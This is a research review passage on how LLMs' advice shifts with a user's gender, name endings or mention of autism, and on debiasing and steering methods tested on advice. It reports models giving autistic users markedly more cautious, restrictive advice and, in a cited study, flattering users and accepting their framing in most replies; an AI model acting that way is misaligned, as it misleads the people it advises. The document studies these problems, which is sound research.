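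In some languages, users reveal a gender without meaning to. An Italian student who can't choose a degree writes "sono indeciso" in the masculine or "sono indecisa" in the feminine. In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether these endings affect which degrees a model recommends. They asked eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for five suggestions, using masculine, feminine and neutral forms.

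In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both a male and a female student. It then suggested medicine, communication science and biotechnology to him, and nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology to her.

The researchers scored each list by how strongly it favoured science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). A STEM degree in first place earned 5 points, one in second place earned 4, and so on, for a maximum of 15. A list with STEM degrees in first and third place would score 8. The table gives the earth mover's distance, in points, between the scores for different forms.

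| Perspective of the prompt | Masculine and feminine | Masculine and neutral | Feminine and neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a student" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| "You are a student" | 2.62 | 0.55 | 2.09 |
| "My son" or "my daughter" | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| All prompts | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

Most of the overall difference comes from the "you are" prompts, which are persona prompts because they tell the model that it is the student. Students asking for advice write in the first person, and for first-person prompts the difference was half a point out of 15. This is still a shift away from STEM for women, but it is less than half the overall difference. Benedetto and colleagues think that training has reduced the bias in ordinary requests but left the underlying association in place.

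Adding a typically female or male name raised the overall distance from 1.20 to 1.73. The endings alone therefore produced 69% of the total distance, and 61% to 76% across the study's three measures. Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, reduced the STEM gap by about a quarter but had little effect on the broader mix of subjects.

The neutral prompts replaced the gendered ending with an asterisk or with @, which stood for the vowel ə that some Italians use in inclusive writing. Overall, the STEM scores for these prompts were closer to those for the masculine prompts, but in first-person prompts the mix of subjects was closer to that for the feminine prompts. The results are only weak evidence about nonbinary students, because students who prefer not to state a gender might also use these endings.

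### Women and men also ask different questions

Audits normally use the same request for every user, but real users write their own. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 American adults write requests for financial advice. They sent the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the results of following its advice throughout life. Requests written by women led to an average share of savings in stocks 2.94 percentage points lower than requests written by men. By age 60, this left the simulated savers with $60,000 (4.1%) less.

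To find out why, the researchers took the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". They then estimated how the writer's real gender and the added label each affected the recommended change in the share held in diversified stock funds:

effect in percentage points = −0.96 × W − 0.54 × L

W is 1 if a woman wrote the request and 0 if a man did, and L is 1 if the label was "I am a woman" and 0 if it was "I am a man". The share was therefore 1.50 points lower for a woman's request with a woman's label than for a man's request with a man's label, and about two-thirds of this difference came from the text of the request.

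An ordinary audit would detect only the effect of the gender label. Much of the remaining difference in advice looks like reasonable tailoring, since men more often mentioned stocks and women more often mentioned debt and safe deposits. Answering the question somebody asked isn't discrimination, although it can preserve a gap in wealth. The label's effect can't be justified this way, because the requests were otherwise identical, but it changed the recommended stock share by only half a point. No single user would notice that, since the share typically varied by 6.5 points when the researchers repeated identical requests. Labels for race had no detectable effect.

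Models' financial advice also differs by gender outside the United States. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, an audit from October 2026, found that models gave men in India more complex advice about taxes and estates than they gave women, and more often directed women toward basic or traditionally feminine skills.

### When users want the model to take notice

Autism is a useful comparison with gender because users who mention being autistic when asking for social advice probably expect the answer to change, which leaves the question of how it should change. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 replies from six models to dilemmas based on twelve stereotypes of autistic people. In one dilemma, the user is tired after work and can't decide whether to join colleagues for drinks.

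Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining such invitations 15.5% of the time when users didn't mention autism and 74.4% of the time when they did. Across all six models, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as common. The models also advised autistic users more often to avoid dates, confrontations and new experiences.

The researchers then checked whether the models were simply applying the stereotypes. They had users state the stereotyped trait directly, for example by saying that they were introverted. The dilemmas this affected most were usually not the ones that mentioning autism affected most. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.33, depending on the model. So the stereotypes explain only part of the shift, and a general tendency toward caution may explain more.

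Wohn and colleagues interviewed eleven autistic people, who disagreed about the advice. Some welcomed its caution as protection against burnout, while others found it condescending. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking somebody out, but another thought the same answer made some sense. Participants also tended to judge the advice more kindly after reading the model's explanation. User satisfaction is a poor test for stereotyping because a plausible reason can make a biased recommendation seem considerate.

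Several participants preferred to describe their own traits and needs instead of giving a label. The same approach could work for gender. If a user says flexible hours matter more to them than pay, the model has a basis for ranking flexible hours first, whatever the user's gender.

### Why the results disagree

An informal experiment from August 2026 found much less bias in GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Signing a request with a woman's name instead of a man's didn't lead to gendered advice, but writing "I am a woman" did. The experiment also compared a user who mentioned Aspen and boarding school with one who mentioned double shifts and an unheated apartment. Gemini estimated that the first earned roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second about $85,000, but it recommended almost the same salary to both ($147,500 and $145,000).

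This suggests that a model can form a strong impression of a user without acting on it. But it is weak evidence about gender, because the salary comparison was about class. The $2,500 gap is also about as large as the average gender gap in three of the four models Born and colleagues studied. A gap of this size can look negligible in a few conversations and still be consistent over thousands, and an informal experiment is too small to distinguish such a gap from chance.

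Some of the disagreement must come from the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's salary gap was ten times as large as Llama 3.3 70B's on the same prompts. Newer models aren't reliably fairer. In the Italian study, Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The effect also depends on how the prompt signals gender, but studies differ on which cue has more effect. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, stating the group had far more effect than giving a name. Born and colleagues found a larger average gap with names than with stated gender, but they changed the models and the task along with the cue. They also paired the names with pronouns, which make gender clearer.

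The form of the question may explain the rest. A model that has to give one number or rank 25 terms can reveal a slight preference that would disappear in a few paragraphs of balanced advice. The subject may also matter. In the August experiment, a cheerful message with an emoji drew more recommendations for romance novels, and a blunt one drew more for science fiction and thrillers. Developers may have trained models to ignore a user's apparent identity in questions about pay or health, where acting on it looks like discrimination, but not in questions of taste. The emoji could also be a clue to what somebody likes to read, whatever their gender.

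To test these explanations, an audit would have to ask the same models the same salary question with each kind of cue, and include nonbinary users. No audit described here has done this with current models.

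## Have debiasing and steering methods been tested on advice?

Audits show that a model's advice can change with the user's gender, but they usually don't test ways to correct this. Born and colleagues measured a salary gap without trying to close it, and *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compares persona cues rather than corrections. Most debiasing and steering methods have been tested only on benchmarks, survey questions or hiring decisions. A few studies change the model or the prompt and then measure the effect on advice. The most direct one covers only women and men, and its correction was tested on a single model that is now obsolete.

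### Merging the advice for a woman and a man

For *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) collected 434 real questions about education, jobs, investments and health from Reddit, Quora and the finance site MarketWatch. One asker had lost a sales job and wanted to know what else to do with a business degree. The researchers made a woman's and a man's version of each question and sent both to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and small versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

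They wanted to know whether women and men receive the same amount of information. Their main measure was the Shannon entropy of the words in a reply:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the share of the reply's words that are the word x. With logarithms to base 2, a reply of 64 different words, each used once, has an entropy of log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Repeating words lowers the figure. Entropy therefore measures how varied the vocabulary is, which is only loosely related to how much useful advice a reply contains.

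Women and men received replies with about the same average entropy on each subject. The researchers also sent each version of a question 50 times to check for differences on individual questions. GPT-4 Turbo's replies differed significantly by gender on 3% to 9% of questions, depending on the subject, and chance would produce about 5%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's differed on 31% of the job questions, and Llama 3's on 38% of the health questions. Prabhune and colleagues describe such differences as rare, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures. The differences disappear in the averages because they favour women on some questions and men on others.

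The researchers also asked GPT-4o which reply in each pair contained more information. It chose the man's reply more often in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o wasn't told which reply was whose, but the published procedure always puts the man's reply first, and language models can favour a text because of its position. Reversing the order for half the pairs would have ruled this out.

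The proposed correction uses both replies:

1. The model writes a woman's and a man's version of the user's question and answers each one.
2. It combines the two answers. If the result has higher entropy than both, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, it tries again with a prompt asking for more depth and a richer vocabulary, and then with one asking it to keep as many of the listed options as possible.
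4. If no attempt beats both answers, the user gets the attempt with the highest entropy.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the merged reply had higher entropy than both originals for 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the subject and the gender in the question. The merged replies to women and men no longer differed significantly.

Both results are to be expected. The process continues until entropy is high enough, and entropy is also the measure of success. Merging replies almost always raises entropy, even if it adds no new ideas. For example, two replies of 64 different words each, with no words in common, have an entropy of 6 bits each, and the merged reply has 7. The gap between women and men closes because everyone gets a mixture of the same two answers.

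Entropy also misses the differences that seem to matter most. When reading the replies, Prabhune and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 quoted higher median salaries to men, and that investment advice for women more often recommended seeing a professional. Changing $90,000 to $80,000 in a reply barely changes its entropy. A merged reply would have to include one or both salaries, and it could give everyone a stereotyped suggestion instead of removing it. No users rated the merged advice. The researchers left nonbinary people to future work, and a nonbinary user would get a blend of the model's advice to women and to men.

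### Editing the request

Another approach is to find the words in a request that influence the reply and change them. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, built a tool for this called ConceptX. It replaces or removes different combinations of the content words in a prompt, collects the model's replies and measures how similar in meaning they are to a target, such as the original reply. The importance of a word c is

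φ(c) = average similarity when c stays − average similarity when c goes

If the replies' average similarity to the original is 0.8 when the prompt contains "woman" and 0.5 when it doesn't, the word's importance is 0.3.

The researchers audited three models with 240 instructions, each of which included "You are a woman" or "You are a man". Many asked for advice, such as tips for career growth or a job interview. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in importance more than half the time in all three models, although GPT-4o mini relied on it less than Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B did. A high rank shows that the word changed the reply but doesn't show whether the change was a stereotype. The instructions also resemble the "you are" prompts that exaggerated the gender gap in the Italian study of degree recommendations.

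ConceptX can also steer a model, but Amara and colleagues tested this on film reviews and harmful requests, not on gendered advice. Deleting the most influential word from harmful requests reduced the share that succeeded against Mistral 7B from 46.3% to 24.2%. A prompt reminding the model to behave safely worked slightly better, reducing the share to 22.3%.

A developer could easily try the same thing on advice by deleting "woman" from a salary question, sending it again and comparing the two figures. Deletion would probably work best when a single word reveals the user's gender. It would help less when the gender shows in an Italian word ending or a long earlier conversation. It could also remove something the user wants the model to consider, as in a question about scholarships for women.

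### Anti-bias instructions and training

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), an experiment on how gender bias passes from a model into students' writing, includes a debiasing prompt for career advice. The prompt forbids stereotypical job suggestions based on gender and tells the model to suggest careers "based only on provided experiences, skills, and interests". This is more specific than a general request to be fair because it names what the model should use instead. The other conditions are a deliberately biased prompt and no added prompt. Comparing the debiasing prompt with no prompt wouldn't isolate the effect of its anti-bias instructions, since it also asks for a friendly tone and short replies. The biased prompt makes the same style requests, so comparing the two prompts controls for them.

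*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two corrections that only changed the prompt on a related task, in which models acted as hiring managers. Most models rated women as more qualified and more hirable than men but still recommended paying them less, and neither correction was effective. The models were advising an employer, not a candidate asking what salary to request, but both tasks require estimating much the same number.

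General training may do more to reduce bias. OpenAI's study of user names found fewer harmful stereotypes after reinforcement learning, in responses to requests that included career and medical advice. That training had many purposes besides reducing gender bias, though.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 3,027 open-ended questions about relationships, loneliness and similar subjects. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%. Some of these behaviours were hard to reduce through prompting or fine-tuning. The study targeted flattery rather than gender bias, but it shows that researchers can test a correction on thousands of open-ended requests without turning them into multiple-choice questions.

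### Steering advice toward a community

The clearest test of steering on advice uses an online forum as the reference group. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) takes 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum, and compares the highest-voted substantial comment on each with replies from four inexpensive models. One measure, the leave ratio, counts words such as "leave" and "divorce" and divides by the combined count of those words and words such as "stay" and "communicate". A reply with three words of the first kind and one of the second scores 0.75.

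The last column covers the 153 posts where at least 70% of qualifying comments leaned toward leaving. Many of these posts were about controlling partners or infidelity.

| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, strong agreement on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
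| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Van Nuenen argues that the models differ most from the forum where it is most certain, and that they recognise harm without telling people they may act on it. The absolute gap does widen on those posts, but the study selected them because their comments favoured leaving, which guarantees a high human score. As a proportion of that score, three of the four models came slightly closer to the forum, with GPT-4.1 nano rising from 38% to 43%. The models seem more cautious than the forum in general, but the evidence that they are especially cautious in clear cases is weaker.

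Van Nuenen then told the models to respond to 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would. This persona prompt closed 48% of the gap in hedging and 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave, but it widened the gap on a third measure by 77%. That measure is the ratio of phrases that give permission to act, such as "you don't have to", to phrases that only offer sympathy or affirmation. The ratio was about five to one in top comments and about one to four in the models' responses.

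The 77% figure covers the models together, with no separate figure for each, but the examples suggest that they reacted very differently. DeepSeek's reply to one user included "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1 nano's replies remained sympathetic. The word list may also explain part of the result. It counts "you can leave" and "you're allowed to" as permission but doesn't include blunt commands, so a model that switched from "you don't have to stay" to "dump her" would score lower on permission even though its advice had become more direct.

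Advice that matches this forum more closely isn't necessarily better, and van Nuenen doesn't treat it as better. Votes on the forum reward certainty, and commenters hear only one side of the story and can't check whether the person has money or somewhere to go. But cautious advice also has risks when a partner is dangerous. The study doesn't compare advice for women, men and nonbinary people, so it shows only that a persona prompt can move advice toward a group in some respects and away from it in others.

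Zhao and colleagues came closer to steering advice by gender, but their tests on posts about personal conflicts measured sycophancy, not whether women or men would find the advice more useful.

### What people want from the replies

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed nine nonbinary or transgender people, eight cisgender women and eight cisgender men. The interviewers showed them stories by ChatGPT 3.5 about a man, a woman, a nonbinary person or "a person" doing ordinary things such as buying a car or applying for jobs. The men in the stories struggled with unemployment and rejection emails, while the nonbinary characters usually struggled with problems related to their identity, most often being misgendered.

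Nonbinary and transgender participants found the stories about nonbinary people condescending and stereotyped. One said a story about applying for jobs reduced a nonbinary person to a struggle over gender. Women also criticised the focus on identity. Several men noticed it too, but two saw nothing wrong. A rating averaged over all 25 participants would therefore have understated the problem for the people the stories were about.

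Leaving gender out of the prompt, by asking for a story about "a person", did not satisfy everyone either. Some nonbinary participants liked the absence of assumptions, while others felt overlooked. ChatGPT still gendered most of the characters, using "she" in 22 of 40 such stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three.

Participants suggested training the model on real experiences of people of different genders, giving every gender equally detailed replies, asking clarifying questions and being open about how the model reaches a response. Clarifying questions seem the most useful of these for advice, because they let the user decide whether gender matters. But Gaba and colleagues asked participants about stories by an old model, not about advice on their own problems. People who approve of clarifying questions in an interview might still find them tiresome when they want a quick answer.

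Preferences among replies to dilemmas have been easier to study on a larger scale. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) analysed more than 1,300 comparisons in which people chose the better of two replies. The 100 dilemmas included one about a relative asking for money when you are short of it yourself. The raters included 113 women and 93 men, but the analysis excluded the nonbinary raters because it dropped every group with fewer than ten members.

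Empathy, as measured by a questionnaire, had a strong influence on people's choices. Llama 3 70B came fifth of nine models overall but was in the top two among raters with high empathy. Raters with low empathy put Qwen1.5 110B first or second. Women reported more empathy than men on average, and tended to rank Llama higher and Qwen lower. The same explanation doesn't work for nationality. British raters shared the women's preferences, but it was the Americans who reported more empathy. (There were only 26 Americans, so this may mean little.)

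Even if empathy explains the gender difference, gender would be a poor guide to the kind of reply someone wants. On a five-point scale of how much people share others' emotions, women averaged 3.18 and men 2.97. If the scores follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man only about 61% of the time. A model that gave every woman a more emotional reply would therefore often give the wrong kind of reply. Asking whether the user wants sympathy or a plan would be more reliable, and it works the same way for nonbinary people.

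### Covering the views within a group

Most steering methods make a model speak as a typical member of a group. For advice, it may be better to present the range of views members hold, which is the Overton aim applied to one group. Wu and Bodhwani looked for tests of this in literature available up to 14 October 2026. They found 70 relevant works, 29 of which stated an aim and tested it against real people's judgments. The table shows how many papers combined each aim with each kind of reference group. The counts add up to 38 because some papers belong in more than one cell.

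| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present the range of reasonable views (Overton) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer from a named perspective (steerable) | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match how common each answer is (distributional) | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of the 29 papers tested whether a model covers the range of views within a demographic subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the gaps they found depend on their search and criteria, so such a test might exist elsewhere.

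They propose two scores for this aim. If H is the set of views that the reference group supports and M is the set that the model presents, then

coverage = (number of views in both M and H) / (number in H)

validity = (number of views in both M and H) / (number in M)

Suppose nonbinary workers support five approaches to mentioning their gender at a job interview. A model lists four approaches, three of which are among the five. Its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75. Both scores are necessary, because a model that listed 20 approaches could reach full coverage with a validity of only 0.25. To compute either score, someone also has to decide when two differently worded suggestions are the same view.

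This aim suits advice because an individual user may disagree with most of their group. If 60% of nonbinary workers would wait for an offer before mentioning their gender, a model that gives only the majority's view presents the other 40% with an argument for something they wouldn't do. A reply that sets out several approaches, with people's reasons for each, lets the user recognise their own priorities, so the model doesn't have to guess them from the user's gender.

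It also needs less data, which matters for small groups. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen respondents holds a view shared by a proportion p of the group is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of nonbinary people hold a view, the chance that at least one of 100 nonbinary respondents holds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994. The same 100 people could measure the share who favour a common view only to within about 10 percentage points. It is therefore easier to find out which views exist than how common they are, provided the survey lets people answer in their own words. Other members of the group would still need to confirm that a view mentioned once is reasonable.

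Some questions call for a direct answer rather than a range of views. A question about a medical fact needs an accurate answer, and a person in danger may need a clear instruction. Somebody who asks for a salary target wants a figure, but the model could base it on the job and explain how different people decide whether to ask for more.

### Which methods reached advice

The table covers the main methods and the genders in their tests.

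| Method | Study | Genders tested | Tested on advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping gendered words in training text | Parihar and colleagues | Women, men | No |
| Preference tuning on bias questions | Paraschou and colleagues | Women, men, transgender people | No |
| Training against stereotype concepts | Lan and colleagues | Women, men | No |
| Training with exercises from psychology | Raj and colleagues | Nonbinary people in the training data, but no separate score | No |
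| Debiasing prompts and activation edits | Karvonen and Marks | Women, men | No, hiring decisions |
| Merging two replies | Prabhune and colleagues | Women, men | Yes, scored by word entropy |
| Editing influential words | Amara and colleagues | Women, men | Only the audit, not the steering |
| Persona prompts | Lutz and colleagues | Women, men, nonbinary people | No, self-descriptions and surveys |
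| Persona prompts | Occhipinti and colleagues | Women, men | No, ratings of texts |
| Persona prompt for a forum | van Nuenen | No comparison by gender | Yes, against top comments |
| Tuning on a group's survey answers | Zhao and colleagues | Women, men | Partly, for sycophancy |
| Tuning on a group's feedback | Ali and colleagues | Women, men | No, replies to gender-related prompts |

Neither of the two methods tested on advice has results for nonbinary people, though other methods do. Activation editing has some of the best evidence for equal treatment in hiring, but the models in those tests only answered yes or no about a candidate. Advice runs to several paragraphs, and editing activations at every word could affect its quality in ways that a hiring test would not detect.

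### A sufficient experiment

The following design is an inference from these gaps, not a published protocol.

Participants would write their own requests about work, money, health or relationships, because women and men ask different questions. Researchers would recruit women, men and nonbinary people separately, so that the smallest group is large enough to analyse. The same model would answer each request under several conditions: unchanged, with a debiasing prompt, with an activation edit, with a persona prompt naming the user's gender, and with an instruction to cover the range of views in the user's group. Another condition would add an irrelevant prompt of similar length, to show how much any extra text changes the advice.

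The researchers would also send each request several times, varying only the gender cue: none, a stated gender, a name with pronouns, or an earlier conversation. Comparing the answers would show whether a method removes differences that only the cue can explain, such as a lower salary for the same experience.

Members of each group would then rate the replies without knowing which method produced them. They could judge whether a reply is useful, whether it makes unfounded assumptions about them and whether it leaves out a view they consider reasonable. The interviews about ChatGPT's stories suggest that ratings from women and men can't replace those of nonbinary participants.

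The rule of thumb for audits, n ≈ 16/d², gives 400 people per group for a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Finding out whether a method helps one group more than another takes more people, because the researchers have to compare two changes, each with its own error. With different participants for each version of the model, the formula becomes

n ≈ 32/d²

or 800 people for each combination of group and version. Showing every participant replies from several versions would reduce that number, since each person then serves as their own comparison.

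The experiment should record what users do as well as how they rate the advice, because people may like advice that does them little good. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference data developers use for training reward flattery. For advice on pay, researchers could ask users before and after they read it how much they plan to request, then find out some months later what they requested and received.

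Researchers would also need to define success in advance. A method could close a $2,500 gap by lowering the salary target for men by $2,500, which would satisfy a test of equality without helping any woman. A better definition would require that the gap closes, that the recommended salaries remain realistic for the job, and that no group rates the advice as less useful than before.

Researchers could start with a simpler version that needs no participants, by adding a nonbinary candidate and a debiasing prompt to the existing prompts from the negotiation audit. This would show whether the debiasing prompt reduces the salary gap and what salaries the models recommend to nonbinary candidates, but not whether the advice is good.
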